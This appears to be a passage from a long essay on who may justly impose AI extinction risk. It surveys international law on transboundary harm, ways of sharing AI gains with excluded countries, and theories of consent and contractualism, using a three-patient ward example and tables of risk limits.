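The articles are also not a treaty. In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should bear the losses from hazardous activities, completing work it began in 1978, according to a United Nations history. Those principles matter because lawful activities can still do damage. *Transboundary harm*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, explains that a state is responsible for wrongful acts but can be liable for harm even when it did nothing wrong.

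In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to climate change. It held that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence in protecting the climate system, and that this includes regulating private companies. The duty to regulate companies is probably the most useful part for AI, because a government could not answer a complaint from abroad simply by pointing out that a company had built the system.

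### Applying the law to AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal obligation to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. The argument relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious and irreversible harm, and on the human right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. Existing rules, such as the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, do not address extinction directly.

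Druzin and colleagues' argument gives excluded countries a legal basis for demanding regulation, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A government that had cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent could say that it had taken precautions. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact legal meaning of the precautionary principle is disputed. And the country developing the AI could reply that delay would lead to deaths too.

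Proof is another difficulty. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and Miller (2023), in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, asks what the Trail Smelter rule implies about China's responsibility, but no international tribunal has ruled on the question. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, notes that the cause of an AI incident is harder to show because people can't easily follow the internal workings of machine-learning systems. For extinction, countries would have to prove their case before the harm occurred, when the evidence consists mostly of disputed estimates.

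Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for precedents in the compensation schemes for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and environmental damage. Options include strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, and pooled funds that pay victims. Such schemes might work well for an AI-assisted cyberattack that crossed a border, but they could not compensate anyone after human extinction. Tran also warns that rivalry between states makes it hard to agree even on schemes for lesser harms.

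Enforcement is the weakest part of the legal approach. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another country normally couldn't sue either of them there without its consent. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the Court, and no country can veto the request, but the opinion would not be binding. The small island state of Vanuatu led the campaign for the Court's advisory opinion on climate change, and a similar group of countries could seek one on what states owe one another when they develop dangerous AI.

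### What excluded countries could obtain

The most direct remedy is to give these countries a share of the profits. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1 percent of world output. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so that threshold would be $1.1 trillion. If a company earned twice that, it might give away half of the excess. An equal split among the 5.4 billion people in Coefficient Giving's model would give each about $100 a year. By the compensation formula, that would make up for a one-off extinction risk of about 0.6 percent for someone who consumes $4,200 a year, but it would be far too little for a risk of 10 percent.

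Taxes would not depend on a company's promise. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), points out that a few rich countries host most of the advanced chips and leading companies and can therefore decide how to tax them. A tax based on use could also raise revenue for countries that have to rent their computing power. But it would raise the least where people use AI least, so it would help Brazil or India more than Malawi.

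Countries would have to agree on any deal before one of them wins the AI race, because the winner would have no reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to share power and resources if they won, because a guaranteed 20 percent is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of everything. These promises would insure each country against the other's victory. A country with no chance of winning can't offer that insurance, so it needs something else to trade. The Netherlands has the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but most poor countries have no comparable leverage.

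Sharing the gains could also make the race less dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two superpowers that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both think the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the benefits of winning, each does best by pausing, whatever the other does. If they think the harm is smaller, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same, and if they think it is smaller still, they race. When winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower level of perceived harm.

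The model includes only two governments. If they pause, they do so because they fear for themselves, and the deaths of the roughly six billion people in other countries don't affect their decision. Outsiders might still influence it indirectly, for example by helping each side verify that the other has stopped.

A treaty could protect outsiders without giving them much say in its decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent progress towards superintelligence. They would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join the council later, but the draft keeps the number of parties small so that decisions stay quick.

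A country that expects little from AI may be better off under a ban controlled by two other governments, because the ban lowers its risk more than a vote in a body that can't stop anyone would. A country that hopes for AI medicine has more reason to object, because the two governments deciding when to end the ban would be ones whose citizens already live fairly long lives.

### What governments have asked for

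Governments outside the leading AI powers have mostly asked for access to the technology rather than limits on its dangers. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. At the United Nations, many developing countries have pressed for computing power, training and a say in how AI is governed. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can forbid a company or country to build anything.

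Governments have also warned about catastrophe. According to Druzin and colleagues, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, 28 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, recognised in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They committed to research and cooperation but did not set a maximum level of risk.

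These requests fit Jones's suggestion that poorer countries care most about the gains. But they would also make sense for a government that was very worried about extinction and thought it had a better chance of obtaining computers than of stopping a superpower. The requests also don't show how much risk citizens would accept. In Australia, which isn't a leading AI power either, half of the people in the SARA survey refused a 1 percent risk even when the offer included 20 more years of life. A much better test of whether poor countries want to take the gamble would be to ask the same question in Malawi or Bangladesh, once with the benefits guaranteed and once with a ten-year wait.

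## Consent and justification to each person

Even if a survey perfectly measured how much risk people say they would accept, their answers would not be permission to impose that risk on them.

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery does not address this point. Whether the patient should have the operation depends on how they feel about risk, how much they value later years and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. The patient weighs these factors and accepts or refuses, and the surgeon has to respect that decision.

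Developing AI is like performing one operation on every patient at once. Suppose a surgeon must operate on all of the three people aged 20, 40 and 75 or on none of them, with a 30 percent risk that all three die. The two older patients would gain from the operation and ask for it, but the 20-year-old would lose four years of expected life and refuses. The surgeon must either operate on one patient against their will or deny the other two a treatment they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, "in the medical arena there are no masses", so the usual rules of medical consent don't cover this case.

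Bostrom acknowledges that different groups would want different launch dates, but he responds by weighting their interests and never mentions consent. Häggström thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". That is harsh, since Bostrom asks what would be good for people and says that no particular policy follows. Still, showing that a launch date is in people's interest does not remove the need to ask them, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would benefit the patient.

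### A veto for everyone

The simplest way to extend the medical rule is to give each person exposed to AI the same veto that a patient has. A patient can refuse an operation no matter how many doctors recommend it. In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, because a medical decision typically involves a single patient. If eight billion people each had a veto, advanced AI would require unanimous consent, which would rule it out.

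In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that people have rights that nobody may violate without their consent, however much others would gain. This view seems to support such a veto, but Nozick saw that it is hard to apply to risk. Almost every act has some tiny chance of injuring someone, so if any chance of violating a right counted as a violation, nobody would be allowed to drive a car or light a fire. A theory of rights therefore needs a cut-off for how much risk is allowed, and the idea of a right does not determine where that cut-off should be.

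Nozick proposed that society may forbid some risky acts but must sometimes compensate the people it stops. If it bars a man with epilepsy from driving, it should make up for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary part of life and he might never have hurt anyone. Nozick did not extend this requirement to someone who plays Russian roulette on unwilling people, or to a manufacturer that uses an unusually dangerous process. Building superintelligence looks much more like the dangerous process than like driving, so on his view a government could probably ban it without compensating the developers.

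Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, argued in 2006 that informed consent should be limited to medicine. Few large engineering projects would go ahead if everyone affected had a veto. But Häggström reports that Hansson also refuses to call anything weaker "informed consent", because a weaker requirement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A veto would also let anyone, even someone who would happily accept AI, threaten to refuse until the developers paid them.

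Hansson also objects that project managers often can't tell exactly who is affected. That problem doesn't arise with extinction, which affects everyone. His most useful objection is that asking for consent means presenting people with a finished plan, when they should have had a say in which plans were considered.

If the three patients in the ward can only accept or refuse the operation now, at a 30 percent risk, the 20-year-old will refuse, because their limit is 25 percent. But if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, it will be just over 24 percent in two years, and all three would then prefer the operation to never having it. Waiting would leave the 75-year-old with a nearly one in five chance of dying before the operation. Whether that is fair is open to argument, but the question would not come up if the only choice were now or never.

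### Consent by majority

Häggström accepts that medical consent does not scale up to whole populations. He considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, perhaps the closest case to AI in the literature, because it too would affect virtually everyone. He still argues, in his 2025 paper, that AI companies need democratic consent, and that they would need it even if extinction were impossible, because success would upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand the subject, but he saw neither when he wrote the paper.

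In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he says might be "a bit much" even for him. He still calls majority approval informed consent, but it is closer to a referendum, since the people who vote no can't opt out.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 contains a similar condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. According to the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, more than 15,000 people had signed by 22 October. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK" (quoted by the institute).

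Under the statement's two conditions, scientists judge how dangerous the technology is and the public decides whether to accept the danger. Both conditions must be met, so the public could refuse even a risk that scientists agreed was one in a million, and disagreement among scientists could delay a technology the public wanted. The statement doesn't specify whose public has to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or how safe is safe enough. The US poll that the institute published alongside it suggests that Americans, at least, would currently refuse.

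A society could at least possibly vote on whether to build the most advanced AI, because a few companies and governments make those decisions. Some people doubt that a whole society can consent to anything. Nobody voted for agriculture or the industrial revolution, and most of us are glad that nobody could block them. But those changes happened through millions of separate decisions, and no one at the time thought they had a 10 percent chance of killing everybody.

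The more serious worry is about the people who lose the vote. On the ward, the operation would pass by two votes to one, and the surgeon would operate on the 20-year-old. In a worldwide vote, a 60 percent majority would expose more than three billion people to a risk they had not accepted. Democracies let majorities impose some danger on minorities, for instance by raising a speed limit or building a nuclear power station. But they also protect some things from majority vote, usually including a person's life.

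Losing a vote is easier to accept when the losers can try again. If a country regrets banning superintelligence, a later parliament can lift the ban, but no one can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to require a larger majority for going ahead than for waiting. It does not fully settle the question, because some people who wanted the technology will die before anyone lifts the ban.

### Consent that nobody gave

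Even if asking everyone is impractical, tacit consent is a poor substitute. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who uses a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's reply applies even better to AI, because moving to another country would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe. It would be absurd to infer that people who accept a chatbot's terms of service so they can write emails have also accepted a chance of extinction, let alone that people who don't use it have.

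A different approach is to ask what people would agree to. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people risk their lives every day for much smaller pleasures. Häggström guesses the opposite, that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a 1,000-year life. Neither cites a survey. Half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused a 1 percent risk for 20 more years, which favours Häggström's view, although immortality is a far larger benefit than 20 years.

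Correctly guessing that people would accept a risk is not the same as getting their consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to John Rawls, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious, because they have to act before the patient can answer. If the patient wakes up and refuses, the doctors can no longer rely on what they assumed. People exposed to risk from AI can already answer for themselves, and many have said no.

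The veil of ignorance has the same limitation. Harsanyi's observer, who might turn out to be any of the three patients, would accept a risk of up to 35 percent. A surgeon could tell the 20-year-old that they would have agreed to a 30 percent risk if they hadn't known their age. The 20-year-old could fairly reply that they do know their age. The thought experiment may show that the policy treats the patients impartially, but it doesn't make someone who refuses the risk count as having consented to it.

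### Risk as a fair exchange

Hansson suggested in 2003 that we should ask whether people get a fair deal rather than whether they agree. On his test, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In road traffic, the standard illustration, drivers endanger one another without having formally agreed to it, but they all get to travel and none is exploiting the others.

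This answers an argument by Decker, who thinks that anyone who objects to AI because it risks other people's lives is a hypocrite, since we risk them ourselves whenever we drive to work or pass on the flu. He adds that once we start arguing about how large a risk is acceptable, we have conceded that only consequences matter. But driving and building superintelligence differ in more than the size of the risk. On the road, most people both impose risks and bear them, and they share the benefits fairly widely. With AI, a few thousand people impose a risk on everybody else, who impose no comparable risk in return.

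Hansson's test is less demanding than a veto, because a person who gets a fair deal can't block it. It is stricter than the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the benefits have to reach the person at risk, not just be large enough to do so. AI would fail at any level of risk if it made only its owners richer, or if a country bore the danger and got nothing. If everyone on the ward had a 20 percent risk and could expect to gain, AI might pass. But the 75-year-old would gain 14 expected years and the 20-year-old only four, and someone would have to decide whether that was equitable.

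The difficulty is deciding what counts as the system. If it is modern technology as a whole, nearly everyone has gained enormously from it, and a developer could claim that those gains justify almost any new danger. If it is AI alone, AI's own benefits have to justify its risks. The narrower reading seems right for a risk of this size. In traffic, people face small risks and receive small benefits throughout their lives, so most end up ahead. An extinction caused by AI could come before most people had benefited from it, and they would have no later chance to do so.

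### What a person could reasonably reject

Contractualism keeps much of the appeal of the veto. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible only if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. Everyone has a veto, but it counts only if their objection is reasonable, which depends on what the alternatives would do to other people. Each objection must be one that a single person could make on their own behalf. We then compare objections one pair at a time, without adding them up, so a million people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death.

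When the result of an act is uncertain, contractualists disagree about what people's objections should be based on. James (2012) describes the dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If people may object based on what actually happens to them, most public policy is hard to justify, since almost every policy harms someone. If they may object based only on what they can expect beforehand, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James, Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar defend versions of the second, ex ante, approach.

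Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a bad limp for life. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About a thousand children will die if we choose the second, but it is the one any parent would want for their own child. Frick thinks we can therefore justify it to each child separately, without claiming that the many outweigh the few.

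Here is what going ahead with AI would do to the expected remaining life of the three people on the ward.

| Risk of extinction | 20-year-old | 40-year-old | 75-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Gains 4 years | Gains 8 years | Gains 14 years |
| 30% | Loses 4 years | Gains 2 years | Gains 11 years |
| 50% | Loses 20 years | Loses 10 years | Gains 5 years |

At 20 percent, all three have better prospects with AI than without it, so nobody has an ex ante objection to going ahead instead of giving up AI for good. (They might still object if waiting a year would make it safer.)

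At a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, ex ante contractualists could disagree about whether AI is permissible. A strict rule would permit a risk only if it worsens nobody's prospects, so it would forbid AI because the 20-year-old's prospects get worse. But *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes the view as saying that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim. If we measure claims in expected years of life, this rule would permit AI, because the 75-year-old would lose 11 years without it and the 20-year-old would lose four with it. At a 50 percent risk, both rules forbid AI, because the 20-year-old would lose 20 years with it and the 75-year-old would lose only five without it.

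An ex post contractualist judges each choice by how badly it could turn out for someone. If AI fails, the 20-year-old loses 60 years of life. If society forgoes AI, the most anyone loses is the 20 years that success would have added. The objection to AI is therefore three times as strong, whether the risk is 50 percent or one in a million.

That can't be right as it stands, and the rule also fails in the other direction. If success would bring 1,400 years, the 75-year-old loses 1,390 years by holding back, so the rule would permit AI even at a 99 percent risk. The usual defence of ignoring probability is that when millions of people each run a small separate risk, some of them will almost certainly die, so their complaints are real even if we don't know their names. Extinction is different because at a 20 percent risk there will most likely be no victims.

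An ex post contractualist could therefore discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will ever have it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the 20-year-old's possible loss counts as 12 years and the missed benefit as 16, so AI is permissible. At 30 percent, the figures are 18 and 14, so AI is impermissible.

| Rule | 20% risk | 30% risk | 50% risk | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
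| Ex ante, nobody's prospects may get worse | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | 25% |
| Ex ante, the strongest claim wins | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | 36% |
| Ex post, full size of the harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0% |
| Ex post, harm discounted by its chance | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | 25% |

The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. For AI, this could somewhat lower the limit on acceptable risk, since people may live with the danger for years before anyone knows the outcome.

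The limits in the table depend on measuring everyone's prospects in years. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) quotes Kumar, who holds that a principle must be justifiable to each person from their own point of view. Many people seem to dread extinction far more than their own death. If their own point of view settles the matter, the most cautious person on Earth sets the limit, which restores the veto. Scanlon avoids this by considering only generic reasons, the ones people have because of their general situation, such as being young and healthy. We then have to judge whether a special dread of extinction is a generic reason. The answer seems to me to matter more than the choice between ex ante and ex post, because it could move the limit from 25 percent to below 1 percent.

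### Sliding back into addition

Fried argues that contractualists can't avoid adding people's gains and losses together. She writes that the ex ante view "proves too little" and the ex post view "proves too much".

The ex post view considers the objections people would make if they knew how a risk would turn out for them. Almost any useful activity will eventually kill somebody, and that person would reject it if they knew this in advance. Fried points out that few people would volunteer for certain death so that others could have a new bridge or avoid missing twenty minutes of a World Cup match. If such objections are decisive, it is wrong to build bridges.

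The ex ante view avoids this, but Fried thinks it does so by becoming a form of aggregation. When people don't know who the victims will be, each person wants the policy with the best expected result for themselves. If the chances of gain and loss are similar for everyone, that is also roughly the policy with the best total result.

Fried allows for exceptions where people know beforehand that the risks and benefits are uneven, but considers them rare. AI is one of these exceptions, because the 20-year-old and the 75-year-old know their ages, and a citizen of a country that will gain nothing may know that too. At a 30 percent risk, going ahead raises the three people's total from 110 expected years to 119, so adding up expected years favours it. Contractualism does give a different answer here, because the strict ex ante rule forbids going ahead when the 20-year-old loses.

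The rule that favours the strongest claim also differs from adding up gains and losses, but its results are not always better. Suppose the ward held a thousand 20-year-olds and one 75-year-old. At a 30 percent risk, the young patients would lose 4,000 expected years in total and the 75-year-old would gain 11. The rule would still permit the operation, because no single young patient loses as much as the 75-year-old gains. This supports the other half of Fried's objection, that when contractualists do avoid counting how many people are affected, the results can be hard to believe.

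Ex ante contractualism has a further problem when a plan has several stages. Everyone's chances might improve if doctors drew lots and killed the loser in an experiment that produced a cure, but hardly anyone thinks the doctors could justify the killing to the loser. Frick therefore requires that each stage of a plan be justifiable to everyone, given what people know by then. Under this requirement, public agreement to a 20 percent risk from AI would lapse if the developers discovered, just before launch, that the system was much more dangerous.

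*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a person's complaint should be discounted only for the objective chance that the harm won't happen, not for people's ignorance of the facts. If the way a finished system works already determines that it will kill everyone, the objective risk is 100 percent, and the developers could not defend launching it by citing their own estimate of 20 percent. This view gives little help to developers who can't find out whether their system is like this.

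### What is wrong with extinction

Contractualists accept only objections that individuals can make for themselves, so they also take a narrower view of why extinction would be bad. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons: extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, because a person who never exists has no standpoint from which to object, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a loss to anyone in particular.

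How humanity ends therefore matters a great deal. Nobody would have a complaint if everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation died contentedly of old age, but eight billion people would have one if an AI killed everyone.

Contractualists therefore cannot use one of the best-known replies to Bostrom, that he ignores future generations. Bostrom sets future generations aside to keep his analysis manageable, whereas Finneron-Burns excludes them on principle. Critics have answered that contractualism itself does not rule out a claim to be brought into existence, but accepting such claims would require considering objections from every possible person who is never conceived.

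Leaving out future people also affects the comparison between a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 1 percent of people. Ex ante, each person's risk is the same, so the two are equally hard to justify. Ex post, with complaints discounted by the chance that anyone has them, the certain deaths are 100 times harder to justify, because someone is sure to die rather than there being a 1 percent chance that anyone does. Anyone who finds that hard to accept probably thinks that the number of deaths matters, that the future matters, or both.

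### Delay has no consent either

People who favour speed can also appeal to consent, because the people who die while society waits for a safer AI never agreed to wait. If the 20-year-old may refuse the operation because it would endanger them, the 75-year-old may also object to a delay that will probably kill them. The same decision applies to everyone on the ward, so either choice will be imposed on someone who did not consent to it.

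A powerful argument against a universal veto is that if both launching and waiting required everyone's agreement, neither would be permissible, yet one of them has to happen. Anyone who says that only launching needs consent has to explain why waiting doesn't.

The traditional explanation is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon who kills a patient by operating against their will does something much worse than one who respects a refusal and lets the patient die. Developers who launched a fatal AI would have caused the deaths, whereas ageing kills people whether or not anyone builds AI.

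A ban, however, actively stops people who want to build the technology and prevents others from receiving it. Blocking a rescuer is normally much worse than not attempting a rescue, but that depends on whether the rescue would endanger other people. An ambulance driver may not drive through a crowd to reach a dying patient, and a police officer who stops the ambulance has not killed the patient. Similarly, the 75-year-old's right to risk their own life for a cure doesn't extend to risking everyone else's.

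The comparison also shows the limits of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. We let ambulances speed, although they occasionally kill a pedestrian, because the added danger is small and the patients would otherwise die. So doing harm may count for more than allowing it and still sometimes be permissible, and whether a risk is acceptable can depend on how much more it counts.

Suppose that a successful AI would prevent all deaths. Delaying it by a year would then allow up to 62 million deaths. If the delay reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, it prevents 160 million expected deaths among people alive today, so it is worthwhile even if killing is no worse than letting die. If the risk starts at 5 percent and also falls by a tenth, the delay prevents only 40 million expected deaths. It is then worthwhile only if a death that the developers cause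 counts at least about one and a half times as much as a death they fail to prevent. Many people would accept that ratio. At a risk of 1 percent, the ratio would have to be nearly eight, which makes the case for waiting on these grounds much weaker.

People who support a delay still owe something to those who will die during it. They could, for example, pay for much more research into the diseases of old age. That wouldn't amount to consent, but it would make the delay easier to justify to the people who lose most from it.

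### Children and people not yet born

About three in ten people alive today are under 18, and they can't give valid consent to a risk like this. If 60 percent of adults voted to accept it, they would make up 42 percent of the world's population. To meet Häggström's demand for a majority of everyone, more than 71 percent of adults would have to agree, unless parents could also consent for their children.

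In medicine, parents can consent on a child's behalf, but only in the child's interest. If AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise added 20 years to each life, a 40-year-old parent with 40 years left would gain two years of expected life, while a 10-year-old child with 70 years left would lose seven. A doctor who learned that a parent stood to gain from a child's dangerous operation would want somebody else to decide. A parent who votes on AI has the same conflict of interest, but no court will appoint a guardian to vote instead. One way to protect children would be to set the risk limit by what is good for a typical child, regardless of what adults would accept for themselves.

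Some people not yet born will be alive when AI is launched. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so if society waits ten years, more than a billion children who don't exist today will be alive at the launch. A failed launch would kill them, and they would have the same complaint as anyone else. We shouldn't ignore them just because we can't ask them now.

The others are people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Decker concedes that the people who would be born in a world without advanced AI would refuse to give up their lives for the sake of AI. But he thinks asking them makes little sense, because the slightest change in the timing of a conception produces a different person. We would have to consult everyone who could ever have been born, and most of them will never exist whatever we do.

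Bioethicists face a similar question in debates about altering the genes that children inherit. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) argues that appeals to the consent of future generations rest on philosophical confusion, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict the practice. Future people's lack of consent is probably no reason against risking extinction either. If it is wrong to risk the whole human future, that must be because the future is valuable or because living people care about it.
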